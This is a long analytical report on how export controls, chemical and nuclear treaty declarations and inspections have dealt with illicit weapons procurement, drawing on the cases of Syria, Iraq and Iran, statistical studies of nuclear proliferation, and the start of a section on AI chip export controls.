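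Annual reporting also makes the comparison slow. Governments had until the end of March 2024 to report on 2023, so a chemical diverted in January 2023 might not show up as a discrepancy for well over a year. Some reports come later still, as a separate count by OPCW (2025) found that 68 of the 88 states with facilities or activities to declare for 2023 had met the deadline.

The national totals do not include the buyer's name either. An official who confirms that a chemical is missing still has to ask the two governments which companies were involved, whereas a licensing officer starts with the name on the application. The OPCW follows up discrepancies with the governments concerned, and in October 2024 officials spent two days in Madrid comparing ways to resolve them (OPCW, 2025).

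### How Syria bought while outside the Convention

Until Syria joined the Convention in 2013, suppliers' export controls were the main obstacle to its purchases, but some purchases still went through.

Some of these sales predated the controls. In July 2014 Britain's foreign secretary, William Hague, told Parliament that British companies had exported hundreds of tonnes of chemicals to Syria in the 1980s, and that Syria had probably used them to make nerve agents. He said Britain had since tightened its rules.

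Later approvals are harder to excuse. In 2013 the German government disclosed that it had licensed exports of more than 100 tonnes of dual-use chemicals to Syria between 2002 and 2006, after judging the stated civilian uses plausible. In January 2012, when Syria was in civil war, Britain licensed the sale of two dual-use chemicals to a Syrian buyer, supposedly for finishing aluminium products. It revoked the licences that summer after new EU sanctions, and said nothing had been shipped. A parliamentary committee later called the approval irresponsible.

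In the British case, the Australia Group did what it is supposed to do. Both chemicals were on its list, so the exporter had to apply for a licence. NTI records that the group's members had also discussed Syria as a country of concern in June 2011, seven months before Britain approved the sale. British officials therefore had good reason to be suspicious of the application, but they still approved it. The Convention's schedules include neither chemical, so its trade rules would not have brought the sale to any official's attention.

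There may have been many unpublished refusals too, so these cases cannot show how much more Syria would have bought without the controls.

### Joining the Convention under threat

In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed more than 1,000 people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. Syria's government denied responsibility. The next month, under pressure from Russia and the United States, Syria joined the Convention to avert American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. The OPCW verified the destruction of all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014 and of all 27 declared production facilities.

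No supplier group could have removed chemicals that Syria already had. The threat of air strikes probably explains why Syria gave them up, but the Convention supplied the inspectors and the legal duty to declare and destroy everything.

Syria's first declaration was incomplete. OPCW specialists checked it for correctness and completeness, and by the end of 2024 Syria had amended it 20 times. The amendments added a production facility, four research and development facilities, a substantial number of munitions and work on six more warfare agents. By then the OPCW had raised 26 issues and resolved only seven.

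Inspectors had constant problems with access in Syria. In November 2018 they detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a government research centre in Barzah, Damascus, and six years later Syria still had not given them enough technical information to close the matter. Throughout 2024 Syria also refused to deal with the OPCW team that identifies who used chemical weapons.

In 2021 the Convention's members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote, after the OPCW found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine. The penalty was unprecedented, but it did not help inspectors find the missing weapons.

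### The Belgian solvent

Exports to Syria also continued after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. In February 2019 a court in Antwerp convicted three Belgian companies and two managers of exporting chemicals to Syria and Lebanon without licences between 2014 and 2016. The shipments included 168 tonnes of isopropanol, a common solvent that can also be used to make sarin. The case did not establish that any of the solvent had gone into weapons.

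Isopropanol is not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules or the Australia Group's list because it is too widely used for listing to be practical. The exporters needed a licence because EU sanctions on Syria required one for high-purity isopropanol. A rule for a single country can cover goods that are too common to control worldwide.

Even so, the shipments continued for about two years. The case became public in 2018 after Syrian Archive, a group that documents the war, and the Belgian magazine *Knack* found the exports in ordinary United Nations trade statistics. Those statistics cover far more goods than the OPCW's declarations do, but someone has to know which country and which chemical to look up.

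### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

President Bashar al-Assad fled Syria in December 2024, and the new government let OPCW teams visit places they had not been able to enter. According to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, and the OPCW now has information about more than 100 others that may have been involved.

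Not all of the suspected sites will turn out to be weapons sites. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and thought Syria might have been required to declare at least four of them. Samples from buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents.

The biggest discovery came that month, when a team visited several undeclared sites in the northern coastal and central areas. It found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets, as well as chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Syria's envoy to the OPCW told Reuters that there were more than 70 bombs and rockets, along with raw ingredients for sarin (quoted in Al-Bab, 2026).

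Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that some of the bombs matched those used in attacks in March and April 2017. By 2017 Syria had been a member of the Convention for more than three years and should have had no such bombs.

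In June 2026 the new government added a production facility, two storage facilities and the hidden munitions to Syria's declaration. The members restored Syria's rights in July. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction it had verified since 2014, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*.

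The work in Syria is not finished. In early November an OPCW team identified equipment that Syria had probably used to make or deliver chemical weapons, according to *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة*, a report from Syria's state news agency, SANA. Earlier in the year, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before the OPCW could account for them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Land mines, damaged buildings and destroyed records will make the remaining sites harder to check.

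Syria's case resembles North Korea's. Inspectors established early that the declaration was false, but they could not find what was missing while the government obstructed them. The OPCW had reported gaps since 2014 but located these weapons only after the government changed. The new authorities have given it more than 100,000 documents, which may also help identify Syria's foreign suppliers.

### Do the controls break Article XI?

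The Australia Group restricts sales to countries that have joined the Convention as well as to the few that have not. Article XI prohibits members from maintaining restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with their Convention obligations and would hamper peaceful trade in chemicals. During the negotiations, non-aligned states argued that this provision would rule out barriers to the chemical trade.

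They argue that a member of the treaty has made a legally binding commitment to give up chemical weapons and accepted inspection, so it gets less than it was promised if other members still treat it as a suspect. Countries outside the Australia Group also complain that its entry requirements are too strict and that rejecting a country amounts to accusing it.

Critics can also argue that the Convention already has a procedure for handling suspicions, the challenge inspection, in which the accusing government has to make a request and inspectors establish the facts. A government that quietly refuses an export licence does not have to show anyone its evidence, and the buyer has no way to disprove the suspicion.

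Australia Group members reply that their controls carry out the Convention. Article I forbids each party to the Convention to help anyone make chemical weapons, including other parties. A government can hardly meet that duty without ever examining what its companies sell. The group's guidelines also commit its members not to impede trade that could not contribute to chemical or biological weapons. A US official described the group as "another layer of control" consistent with the treaties.

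Australia Group members have the better legal argument, because Article XI rules out only restrictions that are incompatible with the Convention, and refusing to supply a weapons programme is compatible with it. Syria also shows that joining the treaty does not prove that a country has disarmed. But this argument justifies only refusals based on real evidence of a weapons programme, not those that protect a commercial rival, and outsiders cannot tell which kind a refusal is because the group keeps its denials secret.

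The dispute continues. Between 2021 and 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted three resolutions, proposed by China, on "peaceful uses" of technology, starting with the one Reitmann criticised. Brockmann writes that many states saw them as criticism of the supplier groups. Every Australia Group country voted against them or abstained, and India, a member since 2018, abstained each time. Kazakhstan is the only non-member that has formally pledged to follow the group's guidelines, yet it voted for all three, so a government can find the controls useful and still resent how the group makes them.

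### What each system caught

The Australia Group probably did more against procurement itself. Its rules cover equipment and many precursors that the Convention does not schedule, and they require an official to review a named buyer before the goods leave. The Convention's trade reports arrive after the year has ended, do not name the buyer, and do not match for 70 percent of the larger transfers. This judgement rests on how the two systems work, because the group has published no record of the purchases it blocked. Officials can also easily approve a suspicious purchase, as the licences for Syria show.

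The Convention's trade bans also had some effect that the Australia Group could not match, because the bans bind nearly every country, including Russia, China and Brazil. From 2000 onwards, no member of the Convention could lawfully sell Syria a Schedule 2 chemical. That ban stopped applying to Syria when it joined the Convention in 2013, even though it was still hiding weapons.

The Convention did far more than the Australia Group about weapons that a country already had. It gave inspectors the means to remove Syria's declared stock, show that the declaration was false and keep the case open for 12 years until they could get into the hidden sites. Without inspectors, Syria could have kept undeclared chemicals indefinitely without any supplier knowing. Neither the group's lists nor the Convention's schedules covered the Belgian isopropanol, which required a licence only because of EU rules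 specific to Syria.

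## What happened when export controls and declarations were joined?

Governments can combine the strengths of export licensing and trade declarations if the seller's and buyer's governments both tell the same inspectors about each shipment before it leaves. The Security Council set up a system like this for Iraq in 1996 and a looser one for Iran in 2015.

### Two reports for each shipment to Iraq

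The inspectors in Iraq knew that licensing alone had only partly worked. According to UNMOVIC's *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005), a review by the last UN commission to inspect the country, the export controls of the late 1980s left Iraq short of precursors and kept it from buying fermenters for a biological weapons plant. Iraq still got more than 1,000 tonnes of precursors through brokers.

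They had also learned how useful a seller's records could be. UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities* describes how packaging found in Iraq led inspectors to a company that had sold Iraq growth media for bacteria. The company told them what types it had supplied and how much. Inspectors used those figures to press Iraq, which admitted parts of its biological weapons programme in 1995.

Resolution 1051, adopted unanimously by the Security Council in March 1996, made such comparisons routine. The rules are in the UN Security Council's *Letter Dated 7 December 1995 from the Chairman* (1995). Iraq had to notify a planned import of any listed item as early as possible. A joint unit of the IAEA and UNSCOM, the UN commission inspecting Iraq, gave the transaction a number, which Iraq passed to the supplier. Before shipment, the supplier's government sent its own form with the supplier's name, the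 item, the end user and the expected date. Because both forms carried the same number, inspectors could pair them even if the two sides described the item differently.

Both sides also used the same definitions, which had the same legal status as the list. But Iraq had to report everything in the listed categories, while suppliers' governments had to report only items that the list specifically identified. For the remaining goods, inspectors had to rely on Iraq's declarations until they inspected the goods themselves.

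Inspectors in Iraq had unusually strong powers. They could tag equipment as it arrived, demand contracts and bank documents, and inspect any place in the country without notice. If they found a listed item that Iraq had not reported, they did not have to prove what it was for. They would strongly presume that Iraq had bought it for a banned programme, and Iraq could lose it.

While sanctions lasted, a separate Security Council committee decided which sales to allow; the mechanism itself did not license sales. Germany's ambassador told the Council that the mechanism would have its full effect only after sanctions ended, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves Export/Import Monitoring Mechanism* (1996). The inspectors left long before sanctions ended, so the mechanism was never tested on the open trade it was designed for.

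Some governments accepted the mechanism reluctantly. Egypt voted in favour but objected that the restrictions had no precedent and no time limit. Russia insisted that the mechanism set no precedent for other countries, and warned of double standards and disputes with suppliers. Only UNSCOM and the IAEA could see the forms, to protect exporters' commercial secrets. Confidentiality also helped the inspectors, because governments shared their most sensitive procurement information only once they trusted the inspectors to keep it secure.

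### What Iraq bought outside the mechanism

Inspectors found no evidence between 1996 and their withdrawal in December 1998 that Iraq had tried to use any declared import in a banned programme. UNMOVIC (2006) said it was highly confident that Iraq had not diverted monitored dual-use goods. These findings concern the goods that Iraq had chosen to report, which it had the least reason to misuse.

Inspectors also found listed goods that Iraq had not reported. Iraq said its factories had bought them on the "local market", meaning from private Iraqi traders who had imported them. The inspectors could discover this only because they were visiting the factories.

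After the inspectors left, suppliers' governments kept sending notifications to the UN, but Iraq stopped. Iraq kept filling in its forms but handed over the backlog only in 2002, when inspections were about to resume. For almost four years, the UN received only the suppliers' reports and had no inspectors in Iraq to check them.

Iraq used those years to rebuild its buying network. It imported at least 380 missile engines through a chain of an Iraqi state trading firm, a private Iraqi firm and a foreign firm. Some of its imports went into the Al Samoud 2, which UNMOVIC ruled a banned missile in February 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, found that Iraq's military industry ran front companies, many formed as early as 1991, for deals it could not make under UN scrutiny. The group also found that Iraq had sought long-range missile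 technology from North Korea between 1999 and 2002.

When a seller knowingly breaks an embargo, neither the seller nor the buyer will file a notification, so the two sets of records still match. In the same way, nuclear accounts still balance when a country does not declare a plant.

Iraq's unreported purchases also show the risk of presuming guilt. Between 1999 and 2002, Iraq bought chemical equipment and biological research instruments, including DNA sequencers, without UN authorisation. UNMOVIC concluded that Iraq had used them for permitted purposes, and Iraq later declared most of what it had bought this way. Inspectors who strictly applied that presumption would have taken away civilian equipment along with missile parts.

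In May 2003, after the invasion, the Council lifted the civilian trade sanctions. Resolution 1051 formally stayed in force, but the government it was meant to monitor had fallen.

### Iran's procurement channel

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran could buy nuclear and dual-use goods openly, but each sale needed the Security Council's approval in advance. According to King's College London's *The Iranian Nuclear Procurement Channel*, this arrangement was meant to keep goods out of any secret programme and prevent Iran from building up excessive stocks.

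*Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017), by the Joint Commission's Procurement Working Group, sets out the procedure. A company had to apply through its government, which sent the UN Security Council a proposal naming the exporter, the importer, the item, and how and where in Iran it would be used. Iran's atomic energy organisation had to certify nuclear uses, and its industry ministry had to certify other civilian uses.

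The Council passed the proposal to a working group of China, France, Germany, Iran, Russia, Britain, the United States and the EU's foreign policy chief. The group had 20 working days, or 30 with an extension, and could recommend approval only by consensus. If it recommended refusal, any two members could take the case to the commission overseeing the deal, which had another ten working days. The Council then had five days to decide. With every extension and referral, an exporter might wait 50 working days.

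Some exports to Iran needed only a notification, including certain equipment and fuel for light-water reactors, the common type of power reactor. Whether a sale needed notification or approval, the exporting government had to obtain the right to check where and how Iran used the goods, and be able to exercise that right.

That arrangement suited governments with experienced export control staff. At a meeting described in VCDNP's *JCPOA Procurement Channel*, German officials advised exporting countries to plan such checks while preparing the application. But the Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* still listed rigorous checks on the ground among the channel's needs.

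The channel gave officials much less to cross-check than the mechanism for Iraq did. The exporting government submitted Iran's certificate with its own proposal, so officials had no separate Iranian report that could reveal a missing shipment. They might still notice an implausible use or an unsuitable buyer.

Goods sold outside the channel were even harder to deal with. If someone alleged an illicit purchase, the country of manufacture told the Council whether the item met the specifications that required approval. The Washington Institute points out that no outside body verified the answer. A government embarrassed by its own exporter could report that the item fell below the threshold.

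The channel was also politically fragile. In VCDNP's *The JCPOA Procurement Channel*, Iran's representative recalled that the channel was one of the last parts of the deal to be agreed, and that Iran needed time to set up its certificates. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. According to Iran Watch's *Iranian Nuclear Procurement Faces U.S. Maximum Pressure*, countries and firms might then avoid even lawful nuclear trade, because reporting it could expose them to American penalties. This risk gave only honest exporters a reason to avoid the channel, since smugglers had never intended to apply.

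The working group received few proposals. In one reporting period after September 2017, it reviewed five new ones, all from one country. It recommended approving four and was still considering the fifth. Of three older proposals, it recommended refusing one, and the submitting country withdrew the other two. Governments submitted no new proposals between June 2024 and June 2025, according to successive reports by the UN Secretary-General. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) records only eight notifications of exempt activities in the second half of that period.

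An empty channel does not show that Iran had stopped buying, because it would be just as empty if Iran were making goods at home, buying them secretly or finding no seller willing to apply.

When UN sanctions returned in September 2025, the Security Council's older restrictions on nuclear trade with Iran replaced the channel. Russia had argued in June that France, Germany and Britain had no legal basis for triggering the sanctions' return. But the resolution behind the channel was due to expire on 18 October 2025, so the channel is closed whether or not Russia was right.

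### A duty to have export controls

Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted in April 2004 after Khan's exposure, combines the two approaches differently. It makes the supplier groups' practice of licensing exports a legal duty for every state, including transit states that no group would admit. Malaysia had no law that covered centrifuge parts, which would now put it in breach of a Council decision.

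But the resolution does not require anyone to report individual shipments and provides no inspectors. States report on their laws to a committee of the Council, which helps them fill gaps. In March 2022, during the committee's latest comprehensive review, its chair told the United Nations that states had made significant progress but that gaps remained and full implementation was a long-term task.

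Such reviews mostly record whether a state has a law, which is easier to establish than whether its officials enforce it. South Africa already had suitable laws when a listed lathe passed through the country on its way to Libya. A rising count of export control laws is therefore good evidence that smugglers have fewer countries to choose from, but it does little to show that the countries with these laws would catch them.

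### The IAEA's trade analysts

The IAEA has tried to get earlier warning from exporters. According to the agency, its staff proposed that the board ask all member states to volunteer information on exports of specified equipment, export refusals and procurement enquiries, along with relevant information from companies.

Enquiries are valuable because they come before any sale. The Additional Protocol's export reports cover only goods that have shipped, so an order that a suspicious company refused would not appear in them. One odd request for pumps may mean nothing, but if firms in three countries each refuse to sell a different part of the same machine to buyers at one address, an analyst who sees all three refusals has reason to ask what is there.

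In the IAEA's account of her working day, one analyst compares declarations with other trade information and looks for inconsistencies in quantities, dates, places, the names and addresses of suppliers and recipients, and descriptions of nuclear sites. If something suggests an undeclared transfer, the agency can ask the state about it.

This work can cover dual-use goods that the protocol's reports omit, but it depends on voluntary cooperation. A company that reports an enquiry loses time and perhaps a customer's trust, and a government that tolerates smuggling has little reason to pass the report on. Safeguards information is also confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many leads the analysts have found or how many turned out to be innocent.

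### When a mismatch means something

The four arrangements differ most in who reported a sale and in what happened if nobody did:

| Arrangement | Who reported a sale | Who could inspect the goods | Result of an unreported sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, Resolution 1051 | Iraq and the supplier's government, separately | UN and IAEA inspectors, anywhere in Iraq | Presumption of a banned use |
| Iran's procurement channel | The exporting government, with Iran's certificate attached | The exporting government | Possible complaint to the Security Council |
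| Resolution 1540 | Nobody, at the international level | National authorities only | Penalties under national law |
| IAEA trade analysis | Some governments by duty, others and companies by choice | IAEA inspectors, within their safeguards rights | Questions to the state |

A common list and a shared transaction number matter because they reduce innocent mismatches. Let s be the share of shipments that someone diverts, and h the share of honest shipments on which the two reports disagree. If every diversion produces a disagreement, the chance that a given disagreement is a diversion is:

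s / (s + (1 − s)h)

Assume that one shipment in 100 is a diversion and that every diversion produces a mismatch. If 70 percent of honest shipments also fail to match, roughly the rate the OPCW found for its larger transfers, inspectors would find a diversion in about one of every 70 mismatches they pursued. If clearer definitions and numbering cut the mismatch rate for honest shipments to 5 percent, inspectors would find a diversion in about one of every six.

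The buyer and seller also have to report independently. Iraq knew that inspectors had obtained information from some of its suppliers, but not how much, so it often volunteered new details and even named suppliers the inspectors did not know about. A buyer who can see the seller's report, or who writes both reports, does not have this reason to be candid.

The right to inspect mattered so much in Iraq because the supplier and Iraq could both fail to declare a sale. Once inspectors had found the "local market" goods, they could tell from the missing paperwork that something was wrong. Without a penalty, Iraq could have supplied the form afterwards and called the omission an oversight.

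UNMOVIC concluded that only national export controls combined with a universal system of notifications and on-site checks could give enough confidence. Its records support this for Iraq, though an inspection body might be expected to recommend inspections. The records are much weaker evidence for a universal system, because Iraq had lost a war, could not refuse the Council's terms and, as the American ambassador noted in 1996, was importing very little at the time. A country with ordinary trade would have far more shipments to report, and its government would have to agree to the inspections.

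## What do studies across many countries show?

Some studies compare many countries over several decades, including countries without known weapons programmes. They mostly measure whether a country tried to build nuclear weapons, or succeeded, and not whether it bought anything in secret, so they provide only indirect evidence about illicit procurement.

### Does foreign help lead to nuclear weapons?

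Restricting nuclear exports makes sense only if foreign supply makes a difference. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, tested this with yearly records for 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He counted a country as a recipient of "sensitive" assistance once another state had given it a significant amount of weapons-grade material, helped it design or build weapons, or helped it build plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. He required at least two sources for each case and found twelve recipients:

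| Recipient | First assistance | Supplier | Nuclear weapons by 2000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1958 | Soviet Union | Yes, 1964 |
| Israel | 1959 | France | Yes, 1967 |
| Japan | 1971 | France | No |
| Pakistan | 1974 | France, China | Yes, 1990 |
| Taiwan | 1975 | France | No |
| Iraq | 1976 | Italy | No |
| Brazil | 1979 | Germany | No |
| Egypt | 1980 | France | No |
| Iran | 1984–1995 | China, Pakistan | No |
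| Algeria | 1986 | China | No |
| Libya | 1997 | Pakistan | No |
| North Korea | 1997 | Pakistan | No (first test 2006) |

Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates how much a factor changes the chance that something will happen in a given year if it has not happened already. After adjusting for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and type of government, he found that recipients were about eight times as likely as other countries to acquire nuclear weapons in a given year. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, recipients were about four times as likely as the rest to do so.

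The result depends on very few countries. It holds if Kroenig leaves out any one of China, Israel and Pakistan, but loses statistical significance if he leaves out any two. With so few cases, it also matters which countries he counts as recipients. India is not on his list of recipients, although Gheorghe traces its plutonium partly to American separation technology. Kroenig also describes Egypt as a country that could not find a supplier, yet he lists it as receiving French help from 1980.

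Recipients also differed from other countries in ways that might explain the result. They had a long-running rivalry with another state in 76 percent of their yearly records, compared with 27 percent for non-recipients. A threatened government has more reason to want nuclear weapons and may also find a supplier more easily. Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* found that suppliers act mainly for strategic reasons and are more likely to help a country that shares an enemy with them.

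To deal with this, he matched each recipient's record for a given year with a record from a similar country that had received no help. After matching, the two groups had rivalries about equally often, and the estimated effect rose to about thirteen times. But matching accounts only for differences the researcher can measure, and a leader's private wish for nuclear weapons is hard to measure.

Kroenig's study also does not test the NSG. The three recipients that had nuclear weapons by 2000 all began receiving help before the group first met in 1975. That timing is consistent with the group having worked but, as with Gheorghe's dates, the NPT could also explain it. Much of China's help to Pakistan also came in the 1980s, when China was outside the group.

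Like Gheorghe's count, his measure leaves out secret purchases through front companies. He includes the Khan sales because he considers them Pakistani state policy. He also assumes that secret transfers usually come to light within a few years, but inspectors did not see Iran's centrifuges until about sixteen years after its first purchase from Khan.

Ordinary civilian help may have a different effect. Matthew Fuhrmann argued in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that peaceful nuclear cooperation also raises the risk of proliferation, because the training and technology make a later weapons programme easier. Kroenig, however, found that countries receiving foreign help with research and power reactors were, if anything, less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Miller also disputes the link between civilian programmes and weapons in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017).

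Suppliers' conditions may explain part of the difference. Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, found that offers of nuclear technology helped persuade states to join the NPT and other non-proliferation agreements. If so, a reactor sale can give a country useful skills while also placing it under inspection, and could on balance raise or lower the risk of proliferation.

### Can states manage without imports?

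Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge of a type developed in the 1960s without foreign help or materials that suppliers can control. He studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and used previously secret American and British government studies. He also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*.

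In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reports Kemp's finding that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. Jenkins adds that several of the other seven could have done so alone.

Kroenig wrote that a state's ability to make nuclear weapons often depends on outside help. This seems to contradict Kemp, but each may be right about a different period. Kroenig's three decisive cases began receiving help between 1958 and 1974, while Kemp thinks the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. Kroenig also found that countries that made their own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity were about 31 times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons in a given year as countries without that industrial capacity. As more countries pass that threshold, refusing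 to sell to them should matter less.

Kemp's evidence comes from countries that did develop centrifuges, so it excludes any case in which export controls led a government to give up at the start. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges independently, but this does not prove that a less industrialised country could do the same. Khan's customers paid for foreign machines and parts, so they evidently expected imports to save them time or trouble.

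Kemp accepts that Libya, and possibly Iraq, struggled, but he blames their political and bureaucratic institutions. He thinks a state still has to know how to run a research programme, and that technology controls can make poor management more damaging. Jenkins notes that Kemp does not want to abolish the controls, because they can force a state to solve technical problems itself and can limit the performance of its machines. Kemp accepts that controls can cause delay, but he doubts that governments can rely on them to stop a capable state.

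Kemp also thinks a secret centrifuge plant is extremely difficult to detect. If a country makes the machines at home, there may be no foreign order for a licensing officer to question and no shipment for an inspector to match. He wants governments to pay more attention to why states seek nuclear weapons. Many of the countries that mastered the centrifuge never built a bomb, so he has a good case that motives matter as well as ability.

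### Delay and leaders' decisions

Refusing to supply a buyer may affect a weapons programme even if the buyer eventually gets around the refusal. Koch's *Frustration and Delay* (2019) considers such secondary effects of restricting supply. A government that has spent years failing to buy or copy a machine may decide that the project is no longer worth the cost.

Koch's *Nuclear Decisions* (2023) gives a broader account of how leaders make such choices. About two dozen states have tried to get nuclear weapons, but few raced to do so after the early Cold War. Their leaders repeatedly decided to speed up, slow down or stop, often relying on what scientists and military officers told them. International constraints also affected these decisions, and Koch divides the nuclear age into three periods by how strict they were. The third and strictest period began in 1975, the year the NSG first met.

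Japan's wartime bomb programme shows how frustration can affect the decision whether to continue, although export controls did not cause that frustration. The programme was short of money and progressed slowly, and its scientists reported that a bomb would take too long to build. They also assumed that the Americans faced the same difficulties. The army minister closed the army's project in June 1945, less than a month before the first American test.

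The same account makes it harder to credit export controls with delaying a weapons programme. A programme may be slow because it cannot get parts, because its managers are incompetent, or because its leader is in no hurry. Koch points out that India's programme slowed in the mid-to-late 1970s even though its rivals China and Pakistan were making progress. Suppliers had tightened their conditions after India's 1974 test, so export controls may have contributed, but the slow pace alone does not prove it.

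*Nuclear Decisions* is based on case studies of nine countries, which allow more detail than Kroenig's yearly records. But Koch has to reconstruct what leaders believed and what their advisers told them, and there is little evidence of either for secretive states such as the Soviet Union.

### Does joining the NPT restrain states?

Research on the treaty is difficult because countries choose whether to join. Suppose that 80 of 100 countries don't want nuclear weapons and 20 do. The treaty is joined by 76 of the 80 countries that don't want weapons and 5 of the 20 that do. Suppose also that the treaty has no effect, so all 20 countries that want weapons start programmes.

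About 6 percent of members (5 of 81) would then have programmes, compared with 79 percent of non-members (15 of 19). This difference comes from which states joined, which is a selection problem, so a researcher who simply compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that the treaty worked very well.

South Africa is an example of selection, since it dismantled its weapons before joining the NPT in 1991. But selection does not explain every case. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes two other possibilities. A government that wants nuclear weapons may join reluctantly, under pressure from allies or to get civilian technology, and then find that inspections make a bomb too difficult. Another may inherit membership from an earlier government and find that leaving would reveal its plans. The treaty would restrain both, but in the data they look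 the same as a country that never wanted weapons.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate these effects in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in a given year, then compared members with non-members that were similar in this and other respects. According to CSIS, they estimated that non-members had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for members.

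Fuhrmann and Lupu also reviewed 13 earlier statistical studies. In six, NPT membership was associated with less proliferation, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Fuhrmann and Lupu's own method handles the selection problem better, but it still depends on measuring how much a state wants nuclear weapons, which governments hide. They tested for this and found that hidden differences between states would have to be quite large to reverse their result. This makes a real effect more likely than not, though its size is much less certain.

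One point in the treaty's favor is that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards, as CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out. This achievement is narrower than it sounds because North Korea separated undeclared plutonium while it was a member.

Fuhrmann and Lupu's comparison also cannot show which part of treaty membership matters. A state that joins makes a legal promise, must accept safeguards and gains better access to nuclear trade. To isolate the effect of inspections, a researcher would need to compare otherwise similar members under different inspection rules. The Additional Protocol offers such a comparison in principle, but states choose whether to accept it, so the selection problem returns. Researchers also have very few outcomes to study. Gheorghe counted only one new nuclear-armed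 state after 1990.

### Comparing the two approaches

Kroenig came close to comparing supply and treaty membership directly when he added NPT membership to his models. Members were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, and sensitive assistance still made acquisition more likely. This suggests that both matter, but it does not show which matters more. Kroenig also did not adjust for the fact that countries choose whether to join the treaty.

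His two measures are also poor proxies for the two systems. A country can receive no sensitive assistance because suppliers refused or because it never asked, and only a refusal would be a success for a supplier group. NPT membership does not show how thoroughly inspectors can look for undeclared activities.

The two systems also overlap too much for a clean comparison. Because the NSG makes full safeguards a condition of supply, joining the NPT changes both a country's inspection duties and its access to imports. The same powerful governments may also have been behind both systems. In an ISSF review, Coe cites work in which he and Jane Vaynman argue that the United States and the Soviet Union "colluded" to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. If a superpower presses its ally to join the treaty and also tells suppliers not to sell to that ally, researchers cannot easily tell which step worked.

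These studies may also miss some successes. Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that American sanctions since the late 1970s have failed to stop weapons programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting them. A study of only the sanctioned countries would find mostly failures. Export controls and inspections could have the same hidden effect.

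### What is delay worth?

If export controls only slow a determined state, their value depends on what happens in the extra time. Let r be the chance each year that something else ends the programme, such as a new government, a diplomatic agreement or a leader's change of mind. If controls delay the bomb by T years and r stays the same, the chance that the programme ends during the delay is:

1 − (1 − r)ᵀ

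If r is 5 percent, a five-year delay gives about a 23 percent chance that the programme ends, and a ten-year delay gives about 40 percent. If r is 1 percent, a ten-year delay gives less than 10 percent. Delay is therefore much more useful against a government that might change course than against one that almost certainly will not. It also gives inspectors and intelligence agencies more time to discover a secret programme.

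Libya is the best example of delay working, because its leaders gave up their nuclear programme before they had a working enrichment plant. In North Korea, more than 14 years passed between the first evidence of a false declaration and the first nuclear test, but other governments failed to end the programme in that time.

Export controls are therefore still useful alongside the work on motives that Kemp advises. Controls can lengthen T, while security guarantees, trade and diplomacy can raise r. Pollack (2011) similarly judged that the two most effective policies on ballistic missiles were export-control diplomacy, which reduced supply, and pressure on importers, which reduced demand.

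But pressure can also lower r. *Nuclear (De)Proliferation* (Petrovics 2018) analysed more than 8,000 yearly country records from 1945 to 2012 and found that the most common coercive tactics were more likely to encourage proliferation than to reverse it. The effect depended most on what a policy signalled about the target's security. These findings come from presentation slides and cover coercion in general, so they do not show that refusing an export licence backfires. But they suggest that a government could lose some of the benefit of delay if it combined export controls with threats that made the buyer want nuclear weapons more.

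## How well have export controls kept AI chips from black-market buyers?

A buyer of centrifuge parts or chemicals could try dozens of supplier countries, but advanced AI chips come from far fewer, so the United States can control most of the supply with help from a few allies. Even so, hundreds of thousands of these chips have probably reached China illegally, mostly after a first sale that looked lawful.

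### One country's rules

Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of the advanced AI chips on the open market. The manufacturer TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. The fast memory in these chips comes mainly from two South Korean companies and one American one. Chip factories depend on tools from a few American, Japanese and Dutch firms, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest patterns.

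The US foreign direct product rule requires an American licence for certain foreign goods made using American technology or software, or equipment derived from them. A Taiwanese chip in a server assembled in Malaysia therefore needs an American licence to go to China, even if it has never been in the United States.

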